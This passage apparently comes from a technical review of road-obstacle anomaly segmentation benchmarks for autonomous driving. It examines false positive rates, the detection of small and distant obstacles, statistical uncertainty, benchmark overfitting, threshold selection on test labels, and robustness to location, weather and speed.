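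Snowflakes in the air can also cause false positives, and a water drop on the lens can hide part of the scene. A network with a separate outlier output, trained on ImageNet objects pasted into street scenes, had the lowest FPR95 in daylight, 0.9%, but reached 54.0% during snowfall. FPR95 rose from 10.9% to 60.9% for softmax entropy and from 2.3% to 10.8% for road inpainting.

### Scoring the road or the whole frame

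All these figures exclude false alarms beside the road. RoadObstacle21 leaves about 61% of the image area unscored, and Lost and Found about 85%. A detector could flag every house and tree in those areas and still have an FPR95 of zero.

The July 2026 test of PixOOD on Lost and Found by de Martino and colleagues shows how much this matters for FPR95 as well as AP:

| Features | AP, road only | AP, full frame | FPR95, road only | FPR95, full frame |
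|---|---|---|---|---|
| DINOv2 | 87.46% | 0.20% | 1.81% | 70.49% |
| DINOv3 | 78.86% | 0.31% | 14.61% | 62.11% |

The full-frame test counts any bin or trailer beside the road as normal, because Pinggera and colleagues left everything there unlabelled when they made Lost and Found. The dataset was chosen for the test in the mistaken belief that it has "complete pixel-level annotations", unlike Fishyscapes and SegmentMeIfYouCan.

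The missing labels can't explain the high FPR95. Both ways of scoring use the same obstacle pixels and therefore the same threshold for 95% recall. At that threshold, the detector with DINOv2 wrongly flags 1.81% of the road. Given the area shares that Chan and colleagues report, it must flag roughly 83% of everything else to reach 70.49% overall. Unknown objects cannot fill that much of a German street. Even if they made up a tenth of the surroundings and the detector flagged all of them, it would still flag about four fifths of the rest.

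The AP of 0.20% is less trustworthy. Obstacles cover so little of the image that labelling 1% of the surroundings as anomalous would increase the number of anomalous pixels about eightfold. The bonnet of the recording car may also have lowered AP. Lis and colleagues masked it out, but a test without "ignore" labels counts it as normal, and networks trained on Cityscapes do not learn to recognise it. If the bonnet filled 5% of the image and received higher anomaly scores than the obstacles, precision could not exceed about 2%, although a real car could mask out its own bonnet.

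Two other results suggest that scoring the full frame need not reduce AP to chance. On Fishyscapes Lost & Found, where the labels do cover the whole scene, Delić and colleagues list an AP of 40.6% for PixOOD. De Martino and colleagues also trained their version on railway scenes and tested it on OSDaR-AR, a set of 1,800 real railway images with computer-generated obstacles. Its best AP over the full frame was 56.8%. But FPR95 was still 29.8%, so catching 95% of the obstacle pixels meant wrongly flagging almost a third of the other pixels.

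De Martino and colleagues conclude that road-only scores are too optimistic because a deployed system has to process the whole image. Lis and colleagues, however, consider obstacles outside the drivable area irrelevant. A car can discard alarms beside the road, but only after locating the road. The benchmarks take the road area from human labels, while a car relies on a network that can leave obstacles out of that area. A realistic road-only test would use the car's own estimate of the road and separately record which obstacles that estimate excludes.

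### False alarms per frame and per kilometre

How many false alarms are acceptable depends on how the car responds to them. If it brakes hard each time, even one per 100 km is a lot, because a car driven 15,000 km a year would brake hard unnecessarily 150 times. *HazardNet* calls for a "significantly low" false positive rate, and none of the benchmarks sets a limit per frame or per kilometre.

According to the published object counts, maximized entropy produced about one false component for every two images of RoadObstacle21 at an overlap threshold of 0.5, or 2.3 per image without the filter that deletes small regions. At that setting it also missed nearly half of the obstacles. No one has published the corresponding counts at 95% recall.

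At 50 km/h and 25 frames a second, the speed de Martino and colleagues aim for, a car records 1,800 frames per kilometre. Slightly under one false component every two frames would amount to about 870 per kilometre. Many of these would be the same crack or reflection detected repeatedly, but even if each false alarm lasted a second, there would be about 35 separate ones per kilometre.

That estimate is probably much too high for ordinary roads. Ramos and colleagues are the only team here to report a rate by distance, one false alarm every 2 km. On their test set, 24.4% of frames contained a false stixel. Their system ran at 22 frames a second, so at 50 km/h the same rate would produce about 770 affected frames in 2 km, or 35 alarms if each lasted a second, compared with the one they reported. The test scenes were deliberately difficult, and the system in the car may have differed from the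 one they tested.

The benchmarks are also too small to confirm that a detector is good enough. If a detector raised no false alarms in 327 independent images, its true rate could still be as high as about one image in 110, at 95% confidence. If each alarm lasted a second, that rate would mean one false alarm every 1.5 km. Filtering over several frames might remove some of them, but measuring a rate as low as one per 100 km would take thousands of kilometres of ordinary driving, nearly all of it on empty road.

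## Small and distant obstacles

The obstacles that detectors miss tend to be small in the image, either because the object itself is small or because it is far away:

height in pixels = focal length × object height / distance

The table applies this to a box 10 cm high and 10 cm wide, seen by the Lost and Found camera, whose focal length is 2,300 pixels. It also shows how much of a 14 × 14 pixel DINOv2 patch the box fills. The last column gives the vertical gap between neighbouring beams of STU's lidar.

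| Distance | Height of the box | Area | Share of one patch | Gap between lidar beams |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 m | 11 pixels | 132 pixels | 67% | 12 cm |
| 50 m | 5 pixels | 21 pixels | 11% | 31 cm |
| 100 m | 2 pixels | 5 pixels | 3% | 62 cm |

A car at 100 km/h needs about 83 m to stop if it starts braking after one second and decelerates at 7 m/s². At that distance the box is less than three pixels high. At 50 km/h the car needs 28 m, and the box is eight pixels high at that distance.

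Objects appear even smaller in wide-angle cameras. Nekrasov and colleagues recorded STU with five cameras that have a 60-degree horizontal field of view and three that have a 120-degree one, all producing images 1,928 pixels wide. If lens distortion is ignored, their focal lengths are about 1,670 and 560 pixels, so the box at 50 m is three pixels high in the narrower view and one pixel high in the wider view.

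### Camera results by size

The obstacles in RoadObstacle21 range in size from 18 to 77,435 pixels. In an image from the Lost and Found camera, the 10 cm box would cover 18 pixels at a distance of 54 m. Chan and colleagues sorted the obstacles by size into eight groups. The group with the smallest obstacles had 66, and the other seven had 46 each. For each group, they measured the average sIoU and the share of obstacles on which a detector marked no pixels.

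Overlap rose with size, and the detectors missed many of the smallest obstacles completely. RoadAnomaly21 showed the same pattern. The benchmark's rule of deleting small predictions may have added to the misses. The groups also combine small nearby objects with large distant ones, since both can appear as small components.

The Small Obstacle dataset is harder. Its average component covers about 280 pixels, compared with 1,700 in the NoKnown subset of Lost and Found. SynBoost, the best detector that Chan and colleagues tested on it, missed 1,009 of 1,203 components at the most lenient overlap threshold. (Their text gives 1,100, but only 1,009 fits the F1 of 14.9% in their results.) Embedding density missed 1,010 and produced ten times as many false components as SynBoost. Maximized entropy, which led RoadObstacle21 at the time, missed 1,159. Darkness and blur also contributed to these failures.

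The 2025 video benchmark of Rai and colleagues includes newer results on the same dataset, but only for obstacles of at least 100 pixels. Even with this limit, the best component F1 was only 14.9%, from EAM. Rai and colleagues observed many false positives on these Indian roads, especially at night, which again suggests that size was only part of the problem.

The minimum obstacle size for Lost and Found is 225 pixels, or 15 × 15. This excludes a 10 cm box beyond about 15 m and a 30 cm box beyond 46 m. The benchmark therefore provides very little information about small obstacles at the distances where a car would have to start braking.

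### How networks lose small objects

Segmentation networks shrink an image as they process it. The image encoder in *ReinSeg*, for example, outputs feature maps at an eighth, a sixteenth and a thirty-second of the original resolution. The box at 50 m is smaller than one cell of the finest map, so its features are mixed with those of the surrounding road. A transformer with 14 × 14 pixel patches has a similar problem, because 89% of the patch containing the box is road.

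Enlarging the scores afterwards does not restore the lost detail. Embedding density, for example, computes its scores on a coarse grid and fills in the pixels between by bilinear interpolation. Suppose a detector computes one score for each 8 × 8 block and gives a high score only to the block centred on the box at 50 m. If the threshold is half the peak score, the detector flags about 39 pixels, while the box covers 21. The overlap is 54%, but the obstacle track would delete the region because it is smaller than the 50-pixel minimum. With 14 × 14 patches, the region grows to 120 pixels and the overlap falls to 18%, which counts as a miss at every threshold of component F1. Many networks reduce this blur by adding finer features from earlier layers.

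Resizing the input can make small obstacles even harder to detect. CC-SAM2, the video detector from Rai and colleagues, takes images of 1024 × 1024 pixels, so a Lost and Found frame loses half its width, and an Apolloscape frame of 3384 × 2710 pixels keeps only about a ninth of its pixels. Resizing may be one reason why CC-SAM2 had an average sIoU of only 15.1% on Lost and Found, compared with 46.1% for maximum logit, even though it had the lowest FPR95, 6.2%.

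Training can favour large objects too. Maximized entropy averages its loss over the outlier pixels of COCO photographs, so one object of 10,000 pixels has as much weight as a hundred objects of 100 pixels each.

A detector can miss many small obstacles and still get good pixel scores. The obstacles in RoadObstacle21 cover roughly 810,000 pixels in total, and the largest one accounts for almost a tenth of them. FPR95 allows a detector to miss 5% of these pixels, or about 41,000. That is enough to miss 100 obstacles of 400 pixels each, more than a quarter of the 388 in the dataset. A detector with an AP of 95% could miss about as many pixels.

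### Lidar results by distance

Lidar measures distance directly, but the STU lidar's vertical resolution is about 14 times coarser than the Lost and Found camera's. Even at 20 m, the 10 cm box can fall between two beams. The returning light also weakens with distance. The formula that *Learning to Identify Out-of-Distribution Objects for 3D LiDAR Anomaly Segmentation* uses for its synthetic objects makes the signal at 50 m only 4% as strong as at 10 m.

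Nekrasov and colleagues scored their five detectors separately in each 10 m range. The table gives AP in per cent:

| Detector | 0–10 m | 10–20 m | 20–30 m | 30–40 m | 40–50 m |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ensemble | 7.63 | 8.49 | 3.42 | 0.38 | 0.03 |
| Void classifier | 2.95 | 1.78 | 1.98 | 0.28 | 0.03 |
| Maximum logit | 2.25 | 1.53 | 1.20 | 0.27 | 0.01 |
| RbA | 1.85 | 1.28 | 0.73 | 0.15 | 0.01 |
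| Dropout | 0.16 | 0.53 | 0.06 | 0.04 | 0.01 |

Beyond 40 m, no detector's AP exceeds about 0.05%, the chance level for the whole validation set. Distant anomalies return fewer points, which lowers AP even if error rates stay the same, but this cannot plausibly explain the whole drop. If the ensemble's error rates had stayed the same, its drop in AP would require the ratio of anomalous to normal points to be some 300 times lower at 40–50 m than at 10–20 m. An object at 45 m still returns about one-ninth as many points as at 15 m, and the road also returns fewer points with distance.

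The STU team also grouped the sequences by object size, which they defined as the largest number of points an object returned, divided by its height. This measure depends partly on how close the car came to the object. The ensemble's AP was 14.4% for large objects, 4.3% for medium ones and 2.5% for small ones.

The team tried removing the road surface first with a program called Patchwork++, so that only raised objects would remain. This worked at short range, but at longer distances and on uneven roads the program often left patches of road behind or removed objects along with the road.

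### Resolution, perspective and extra sensors

Doubling a camera's resolution doubles the distance at which an object has a given height in pixels, but also quadruples the number of pixels to process. The direct evidence that higher resolution helps dates from 2016, when Pinggera and colleagues found that halving the resolution hurt detection of the smallest and most distant obstacles. A car could process fewer pixels by using high resolution only for the road. In Lost and Found, the scored road covers about 15% of the image, so the road at double resolution would have 60% as many pixels as the original full frame. The car would first have to find the road without leaving out the obstacles on it.

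A detector can also use perspective. If the camera is 1.2 m above a flat road, a 10 cm object's height in the image is always a twelfth of the distance from its base to the horizon. The detector can therefore look for smaller objects higher up in the image and reject specks of an implausible size. This method is least reliable far away, where the detector needs it most. At 100 m, the object's base is only 28 rows below the horizon. If the car's nose dips by half a degree under braking, the scene moves up by 20 rows, and a detector that doesn't correct for this would place the object more than 300 m away. Liu and colleagues use perspective in ClimaOoD by drawing distant anomalies smaller, but they change too many other things at once for their results to show how much this helps.

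Depth helps most at short range. The stereo detector's 5 cm obstacles were only 20 m away, and Singh and colleagues' lidar-guided system detected a larger share of the obstacles within 50 m than of obstacles at all distances.

For lidar detectors, adding cameras has brought a clear gain in one recent test. In November 2026, *ReinSeg* reported results on STU's validation set for a detector that adds eight camera views to LIDO:

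| | LIDO, lidar only | With cameras |
|---|---|---|
| AP | 27.5% | 35.7% |
| FPR95 | 34.9% | 10.6% |
| Normal points flagged per scan at 95% recall | 34,500 | 10,500 |

Part of the gain came from further training of the lidar network on STU scans. Adding the cameras to that retrained network raised AP by 5.65 points and improved results on 16 of the 19 sequences. The detector runs at 21.8 frames per second. An average scan has only about 45 anomalous points, so nearly all flagged points are still false alarms.

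The cameras probably help by recognising ordinary surroundings rather than by revealing small objects. The detector reduces each image to a grid of 8 × 14 cells, each covering roughly 150 × 140 pixels of the original, while the 10 cm box at 50 m is at most three pixels high. Most of LIDO's false alarms were on the road surface, where recognising ordinary road would help most. The gains are averaged over all points up to 50 m, so they don't show whether detection improved at long range.

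Cameras gave no consistent benefit on DriveOSS. When Yan and colleagues added a camera to the LCPS network, FPR95 improved with maximum logit but worsened from 47.3% to 54.7% with maximum softmax, and each frame took 94 ms longer to process. The way the sensors are combined may explain the difference. Yan and colleagues trained their fused networks to recognise known classes, and suggest that the resulting features do not necessarily separate unknown objects. The STU detector keeps the lidar network and its scoring rule fixed, and lets the images change each point's features by at most 10% of their length, a limit its developers found essential. It also uses all eight cameras, whereas the DriveOSS networks use only the front one.

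### Whether the leaders have closed the gap

SegmentMeIfYouCan's breakdown by size dates from 2021, before any of the current leaders. Average sIoU is the best substitute, because it gives every obstacle equal weight. The table compares two detectors from 2021 with three from the 2025 survey of Shoeb and colleagues, all on the obstacle track:

| Detector | AP | Average sIoU |
|---|---|---|
| Road inpainting, 2021 | 52.6% | 57.6% |
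| Maximized entropy, 2021 | 85.1% | 47.9% |
| RbA | 95.1% | 53.3% |
| LR | 92.0% | 62.9% |
| UNO | 93.2% | 71.0% |

RbA's AP is 42 points higher than road inpainting's, but it covers the average obstacle slightly less well. Much of its AP lead therefore comes from fewer false positives and from pixels on larger obstacles. UNO does clearly better on individual obstacles, but it could have missed all 66 of the smallest and still reached its average sIoU of 71% if it averaged 86% on the other 322. SAFe has the highest AP on this track but no published sIoU.

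Object size still makes a large difference on OoDIS, where Mask2Anomaly's instance AP is 32.2% on the largest objects but 13.7% on average over the benchmark.

For lidar, NDP has raised AP on the STU test set to 61.3%, but that score too depends mostly on nearby objects. An object at 10 m returns about 25 times as many points as the same object at 50 m, and the benchmark excludes objects with fewer than five points. It also covers only the first 50 m, while a car at 100 km/h needs 83 m to stop. Its labels extend to 150 m, so a test at longer range would not need new recordings.

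## Small test sets, repeated use and tuning on test labels

The four best detectors that Delić and colleagues list for the obstacle track of SegmentMeIfYouCan score between 94.2% and 95.5% AP. Gaps this small may not show which detector is better, because the scores could change with different test images and researchers may have already adapted their detectors to the existing ones.

### How uncertain a score is

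If a detector finds a share p of n independent obstacles, the 95% confidence interval is roughly

p ± 1.96 × √(p(1 − p) / n)

RoadObstacle21 has 388 obstacles (counted as components), so a detection rate of 95% is uncertain by about 2 points either way. Maximized entropy detected 54% of the obstacles at an overlap threshold of 0.5, with an uncertainty of 5 points.

The obstacles are not independent, however. Chan and colleagues list only eight scenes for the whole set, and their breakdown by road surface has seven groups. If glare hides one obstacle on the wet road, it probably hides others too. The usual correction multiplies the uncertainty by

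√(1 + (m − 1)ρ)

where m is the average number of obstacles per scene, here about 48, and ρ is the correlation between the results for two obstacles in the same scene. Nobody has published ρ for this dataset. Even a modest value of 0.1 would make the 2 points about 5, as if the set contained only 67 independent obstacles.

RoadAnomaly21 has fewer components (262), but every image shows a different scene. Maximized entropy's 56% detection rate there is uncertain by 6 points if the components are independent, and by about 8 if ρ within an image is as high as 0.5. On the obstacle track, a ρ of only 0.1 would make the method's detection rate uncertain by 12 points. RoadAnomaly21 may therefore give the more reliable score even though it is smaller.

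Comparing two detectors on the same images removes some of the uncertainty, because both face the same conditions, such as glare. In the 2021 results by road surface, maximized entropy had a higher AP than SynBoost on all seven surfaces, by 11.5 points on average. Treating the surfaces as a random sample of roads gives a rough uncertainty of 9 points either way, so the lead is probably real. Its average lead over road inpainting was similar, at 11.8 points, but the uncertainty was 21 points, because road inpainting did much better on the motorway and much worse on the cracked road. The pooled scores, 85.1% for maximized entropy and 52.6% for road inpainting, make this lead look far more secure than it is.

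Delić and colleagues don't report SAFe's results by surface, so outsiders can't repeat this check on its 0.4-point lead over RbA. But a single object could account for a gap that small. The obstacles cover about 810,000 pixels in total, and 0.4% of that is an obstacle of 57 × 57 pixels. The labels are also too imprecise for differences this small. The average obstacle is about 46 pixels across, so moving its outline inwards by one pixel changes the label of 9% of its area.

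Chan and colleagues cite a paper on confidence intervals for AP but report none. Because the labels are hidden, only the organisers could estimate the intervals, by repeatedly drawing whole scenes at random and recomputing the scores.

### Near-identical frames in Lost and Found

The NoKnown subset of Lost and Found is much larger, with 1,709 components in 1,043 images, but many of those images are consecutive labelled frames from one video. Chan and colleagues show four frames from a sequence of 18 in which the street, the obstacle and even its distance are almost the same.

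The released dataset has about 20 labelled frames per sequence, so the NoKnown images probably come from about 50 sequences. At 1.6 obstacles per frame, that makes roughly 85 separate placements of an object on a road. Road inpainting found 56% of the 1,709 components. The uncertainty is 2.4 percentage points if all the components are independent, but 10.5 if each placement counts once. The true uncertainty is somewhere between the two, because an obstacle changes in size as the car approaches.

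The repetition also gives more weight to long sequences. An object that appears in 18 frames counts three times as much as one that appears in six, even in the component scores, which are meant to treat objects equally. The repetition doesn't put test scenes in the training data, because Pinggera and colleagues recorded the training and test sequences in different places. For Fishyscapes, Blum and colleagues thinned out the repetitive sequences, labelling at least every sixth image.

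### Validation images that are easier than the test

Developers can check their detectors on the 30 labelled validation images of the obstacle track. All eleven detectors that Chan and colleagues tested had a higher AP on these images than on the hidden test set. The table shows five of them, in per cent:

| Detector | AP, validation | AP, test | FPR95, validation | FPR95, test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
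| Maximum softmax | 43.4 | 15.7 | 3.8 | 16.6 |
| Image resynthesis | 70.3 | 37.2 | 1.3 | 4.7 |
| Road inpainting | 90.4 | 52.6 | 98.9 | 47.1 |
| SynBoost | 81.4 | 70.3 | 2.8 | 3.1 |
| Maximized entropy | 94.4 | 85.1 | 0.4 | 0.8 |

A difference in the share of obstacle pixels could explain some of the gap in AP, but not softmax's much lower FPR95 on the validation images. The choice of roads probably matters most. Softmax's AP ranges from 2% to 69% across the seven test surfaces, and the validation images show only a few kinds of road.

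The order of the eleven detectors hardly changes (rank correlation 0.98). Researchers can therefore use the validation images to identify a very weak detector. The images are less useful for choosing between good ones, since road inpainting is 9 points better than SynBoost on the validation images but 18 points worse on the test set.

Results on the anomaly track's ten validation images are an even less reliable guide to test results. Image resynthesis scores 8 points higher than SynBoost on the validation images but 4 points lower on the test set, and maximized entropy does worse on the validation images than on the test set. The ten images contain only 16 components, so missing one changes the detection rate by about 6 points.

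The road-aware CLIP detector scored 93.2% on the obstacle validation images, but maximized entropy, an older method from 2021, scored 94.4%.

### A threshold chosen on the test labels

For the component scores, the benchmark's software by default uses the threshold with the best pixel-level F1 over the whole test set:

δ\* = the δ that maximises 2 × precision(δ) × recall(δ) / (precision(δ) + recall(δ))

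The software needs the hidden test labels to find this threshold. Teams don't see the labels, but their detectors benefit from them.

Chan and colleagues plotted component F1 against the threshold for six detectors to see how much the rule matters. For most of them, δ\* gave close to the best possible component F1. The largest gaps were 2.8 points for maximized entropy on the anomaly track and 4.1 points for softmax on the obstacle track. They concluded that the rule is a legitimate default, but 4.1 points is a large gap for softmax, whose component F1 at δ\* was only 6.9%.

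Shoeb and colleagues object in their 2025 survey that developers rarely have enough labelled anomalies to choose a threshold this way, and a car on the road has none. They also argue that the rule hides how greatly a small change in threshold can affect some detectors' results.

Suppose a detector scores obstacles above 0.9, dry road below 0.3 and wet road at about 0.8. A developer with only dry roads to test on might reasonably choose a threshold of 0.6, and the car would flag the whole road whenever it rained. The benchmark's software, which also has labels for the wet road, would choose a threshold between 0.8 and 0.9, and the component scores would look excellent.

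The sensitivity study doesn't address this objection because it compares δ\* with the best threshold for the same test images, and finding either one requires the test labels. A car has to use a threshold chosen on other images, and no one has measured how much performance drops on SegmentMeIfYouCan when the threshold is chosen that way. FPR95 has the same limitation because its threshold also comes from the test labels. AP is computed without choosing a threshold, so it doesn't measure this drop either.

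Shoeb and colleagues see the Maximal Detection Margin, introduced with the detector Maskomaly, as a step towards exposing this sensitivity. It would be simpler to fix the threshold on separate images before scoring, as DriveOSS does for open IoU, but the current validation images are too unrepresentative. A developer could also choose a threshold without labelled anomalies, by setting it to flag a small, fixed share of ordinary road footage.

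### Signs of overfitting

There are several reasons to suspect that overfitting helps some of the leading detectors, though nobody has shown that it explains their scores. Chan and colleagues themselves warned in 2021 that, even with hidden labels, researchers might design methods that overfit to the benchmark.

Overfitting to a benchmark can happen without cheating. If ten equally good detectors each have an independent random error of one point, the best will on average score 1.5 points above its true level. The same happens when one team tries ten variants and publishes the best. An effect of this size could produce the current gaps between the top methods on the obstacle track.

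Public labels make this kind of selection easier, because a team can test as many variants as it likes, but the scores show no sign of heavy tuning on public labels. On the NoKnown subset, whose labels are public, the best published AP rose only from 83.0% in 2021 to 85.1% in Shoeb and colleagues' 2025 comparison. On the obstacle track, whose labels are hidden, it rose from 85.1% to 95.1%. Mistakes in the NoKnown labels may limit further progress there, or teams may care more about the leaderboard.

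The hidden anomaly track also overlaps with public data. Of the 100 images in RoadAnomaly21, 32 come from RoadAnomaly, whose labels are public, although Chan and colleagues relabelled the images in finer detail. Delić and colleagues used RoadAnomaly as one of three validation sets when they compared designs for SAFe, and other teams may well have done the same. These comparisons could have favoured designs that do well on the shared images, but the effect on the hidden test scores is unknown. The overlap cannot explain SAFe's first place on the obstacle track, which has different images.

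Teams can also choose training outliers that happen to resemble the test objects. The test images are public, so anyone can see that they contain animals and stuffed toys. Shoeb and colleagues worry that models trained with outliers may overfit to those objects, and note that different methods use different outlier datasets. There is no evidence that any team chose its outliers by looking at the test images. SAFe leads the obstacle track without using any training outliers.

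The order of the best detectors changes a great deal between benchmarks. RbA has the highest AP on the obstacle track in Shoeb and colleagues' results but the seventh highest on NoKnown, and PixOOD's ranks are the reverse. Across the 16 detectors with results on both, the rank correlation is 0.80. The same nine detectors take the top nine places on both, but the correlation among those nine is 0.15.

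A detector may do worse on a second benchmark because it overfitted to the first, or because it is good on gravel and poor in German car parks. Small random differences would also change the order of the nine detectors, since their APs on NoKnown are all within about 7 points. On the Indian roads of ISSU, Mask2Anomaly's AP for obstacles in video frames is only 30.7% when it trains on Cityscapes, compared with 93.2% on the obstacle track. It is still only 30.0% after training on Indian streets, so unfamiliar streets don't fully explain the gap. The video frames also come from a cheaper camera, so overfitting is only one possible explanation. A convincing test would run the old detectors, unchanged, on new images of the same kind as the old ones.

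### Hidden labels and fresh images

Blum and colleagues designed Fishyscapes Web as such a test, with old detectors running on newly pasted objects. An edition from October 2020 followed the two from 2019, and Wizwand's *Anomaly Segmentation on Fishyscapes Web Oct. 2020 v1 (test)*, a page on a site that collects benchmark results, lists scores for it. The table gives AP in per cent:

| Detector | March 2019 | June 2019 | October 2020 |
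|---|---|---|---|
| Softmax entropy | 23.6 | 23.8 | 16.6 |
| Bayesian DeepLab | 52.1 | 54.7 | 35.8 |
| Dirichlet DeepLab | 27.7 | 43.6 | 30.0 |

All three lost about a third of their AP between June 2019 and October 2020. Softmax entropy has no anomaly detector to tune, so overfitting can hardly explain its drop. The new images were probably harder, or their anomalies covered fewer pixels. Wizwand also lists embedding density at 29.2%, but doesn't specify which version. In June 2019 the best version scored 41.9% and a simpler one 30.4%, so the drop may be large or small. So Fishyscapes Web has produced no clear evidence of overfitting.

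At the planned pace of one edition every three months, there would have been more than 30 by now. No results from an edition after October 2020 seem to be available, so this defence appears to have lapsed. Many recent papers report Fishyscapes scores on its public validation images instead of the hidden test set. SAFe compared its designs on these same validation images, so its 81.3% on Fishyscapes Lost & Found is probably somewhat too high.

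SegmentMeIfYouCan is still in use, and new papers reported results on both of its tracks in July and September 2026. Its labels remain hidden, but its images are public, and a determined team could label the obstacle track's 327 photographs by hand. WildDash, another driving benchmark with hidden labels, gives each team a limited number of submission slots and does not publish pictures comparing predictions with the labels, because people could use them to work the labels out. Chan and colleagues mention no limit on submissions to SegmentMeIfYouCan. The obstacle track also still uses the same images as in 2021, so researchers have had five years to learn which designs do well on its eight scenes.

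## What the scores say about the safety of a vehicle

Chan and colleagues warned in SegmentMeIfYouCan that people might mistake the benchmark's results for safety guarantees. They wrote that the benchmark "cannot certify fitness for real-world deployment" because its results hold only for the training set-up it specifies and its datasets are far too small to represent every kind of anomaly.

A good score on the obstacle track leads to safer driving only if several other things are true:

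1. The test objects resemble what lies on real roads.
2. The detector works as well in other places and other weather.
3. It runs fast enough on the car's computer.
4. The car responds correctly to what the detector finds.

Even then, the score does not show how large the safety benefit is, because that depends on how often the car encounters each kind of object and how much harm each kind of error causes.

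### Staged objects and real traffic

Shoeb and colleagues consider the street scenes in current datasets too simple, mainly because safety rules limit what a team can stage and record. Obstacles usually stand in plain view on a quiet road. Partly hidden and moving obstacles are still largely missing, although a dog running out from behind a parked van is harder to detect and leaves less time to brake.

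*A Dataset for Semantic Segmentation in the Presence of Unknowns* introduced ISSU, which comes closer to ordinary traffic. Its images come from recordings of crowded Indian roads, some made in rain or poor light. The anomalies include animals, water tanks, rope, piles of sand, deep potholes and fruit from roadside stalls. The test data consist of 980 single images and 1,140 labelled video frames.

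The annotators counted an unknown object as an anomaly only if it was on the road or within two metres of it. They marked unknown objects that are common in India, such as auto-rickshaws, as void, so false alarms on them do not affect the score, even though a car that braked for every auto-rickshaw would barely be able to drive through an Indian city.

### Changing the place

In most comparisons between benchmarks, the streets and the objects change together, so it is hard to tell which caused a drop in the score. ISSU separates the two because it has its own training set of 3,436 images without anomalies. Researchers can train the same detector on either these images or Cityscapes, which has a similar number (2,975), and use the same test images for both. Any difference in the score then comes from the training streets.

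The table shows results on the single images. The later figures for PEBAL and SAFe come from Delić and colleagues. Each cell gives two percentages, the first after training on Indian streets and the second after training on Cityscapes.

| Detector | AP, road only | FPR95, road only | FPR95, full scene |
|---|---|---|---|
| RbA | 95.8 / 76.1 | 1.7 / 68.9 | 3.9 / 80.7 |
| UNO | 94.0 / 66.3 | 1.2 / 90.8 | 3.0 / 92.9 |
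| PEBAL | 92.5 / 73.6 | 1.9 / 40.8 | 4.4 / 64.9 |
| PixOOD | 93.1 / 92.3 | 4.3 / 5.1 | 39.4 / 73.7 |
| SAFe | 95.8 / 93.8 | 1.5 / 1.7 | 17.7 / 16.9 |

RbA and UNO are excellent on familiar streets, but on unfamiliar ones they reach 95% recall only by flagging most of the normal pixels. At a stricter threshold that flags only 5% of the known pixels in the full scene, RbA misses 4% of the anomalous pixels after training on Indian streets and 21% after training on Cityscapes.

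PixOOD and SAFe transfer well on the road itself. Laskar and colleagues suggest that roads look much the same everywhere, while their surroundings differ.

A company could respond by training on the streets where its cars will drive, which would help a great deal but would not be enough if the camera also changed. After training on Indian streets, RbA's AP in the full scene was 79.1% on ISSU's single images but only 37.7% on its video frames, which come from a consumer dashcam. FPR95 rose from 3.9% to 29.4%. Anomalous pixels are rarer in the video frames, but at unchanged error rates this could have lowered AP only to about 69%.

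### Changing the weather

ISSU also compares clear daytime images with a group that combines night, dawn, rain and fog. For detectors trained on Indian streets, the results on the single images in per cent were:

| Detector | AP, day | AP, poor light or weather | FPR95, day | FPR95, poor light or weather |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RbA | 79.6 | 75.4 | 3.4 | 74.4 |
| EAM | 77.3 | 74.5 | 3.6 | 14.7 |
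| PEBAL | 65.4 | 58.9 | 3.7 | 16.9 |
| PixOOD | 34.2 | 5.6 | 32.5 | 60.6 |

RbA's AP hardly falls, but its FPR95 rises to 74.4%. Its score for all the single images together, 3.9%, gives no hint of this. The training images included some taken in poor conditions, so these conditions were not even new to the detector. (The paper also lists UNO, but with exactly the same three scores as EAM in poor conditions, which is probably a copying error.)

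ComsAmy covers more kinds of weather and landscape. Xia and colleagues collected 250 images in clear weather and 218 in rain, fog, frost, blizzards, sandstorms or darkness. The 48 types of anomaly appear in settings that range from city streets to deserts and polar regions. The detectors in the table trained on Cityscapes, and each cell gives AP, then FPR95, in per cent:

| Detector | Clear weather | Bad weather or night |
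|---|---|---|
| Maximum softmax | 32.9 / 68.3 | 19.3 / 83.1 |
| PEBAL | 40.4 / 55.4 | 21.3 / 84.2 |
| RPL | 65.4 / 43.6 | 49.7 / 61.4 |
| Mask2Anomaly | 68.9 / 59.7 | 47.3 / 62.0 |

Mask2Anomaly does badly even on ComsAmy's clear images, although Xia and colleagues emphasise the effect of weather. They report an AP of 88.7% and an FPR95 of 14.6% for it on RoadAnomaly21, where anomalies cover about the same share of the pixels. Its FPR95 is 45 points higher on ComsAmy's clear images, and bad weather adds only another two points. Unfamiliar landscapes and objects are a likely cause of the 45-point increase.

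The comparison doesn't isolate the effect of weather, because the two groups contain different photographs, and the objects may be smaller or stranger in one of them. The same problem affects the breakdown by type of weather, in which scores fell most in rain, blizzards and sandstorms, and less at night and in frost and fog.

Xia and colleagues also retrained Mask2Anomaly with generated objects and a new loss. This raised its AP to 72.9% in clear weather and 52.3% in bad weather, so the gap remained above 20 points. Delić and colleagues did not test SAFe on ComsAmy, and SAFe's results on Indian roads do not show how it would perform in a blizzard.

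### Speed on the car's computer

RbA, UNO and EAM use a backbone with about 200 million parameters, which Shoeb and colleagues consider impractical for real-time use in a car. SAFe is slower still. It needs 7.7 seconds per image, and a car at 50 km/h travels 107 m in that time. Without Segment Anything 3, SAFe would need about two seconds, in which the car would travel 27 m, but its AP on the Fishyscapes Lost & Found validation images would fall from 81.3% to 60.4%.

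The small version of PixOOD from de Martino and colleagues is fast enough, running at 75 frames per second on images 640 pixels wide and at 35 on images 896 pixels wide. These speeds exclude loading and preparing the image, and a real car would also need computing power for its other tasks.

The network's AP of 87.5% on Lost and Found comes from full-size images, so it is weak evidence for the faster settings, which use smaller images. At a width of 640 pixels, each patch the network processes covers about 45 × 45 pixels of the original image, which is larger than the average obstacle in the NoKnown subset. The only accuracy figures at the faster settings come from railway scenes with computer-generated obstacles, where AP was 46.8% at a width of 896 pixels and 39.5% at 640.

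### From detection to braking

Shoeb and colleagues found little research on how anomaly segmentation affects a car's planning. No study from 2025 or 2026 seems to compare detectors' scores on these benchmarks with collisions in closed-loop driving, where the car's actions determine what it sees next. No one seems to have published a comparison with road data either, although carmakers may have made one privately. Delić and colleagues leave connecting SAFe to a control loop to future work.

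*Fail2Drive* (Gerstenecker, Geiger and Renz, 2026) tests complete driving models on 100 pairs of short routes in the CARLA simulator. The two routes in a pair have the same location and traffic, but one contains something unfamiliar, such as a new kind of obstacle or an animal in place of a pedestrian. Across seven models, the success rate was on average 22.8% lower, in relative terms, on the unfamiliar routes.

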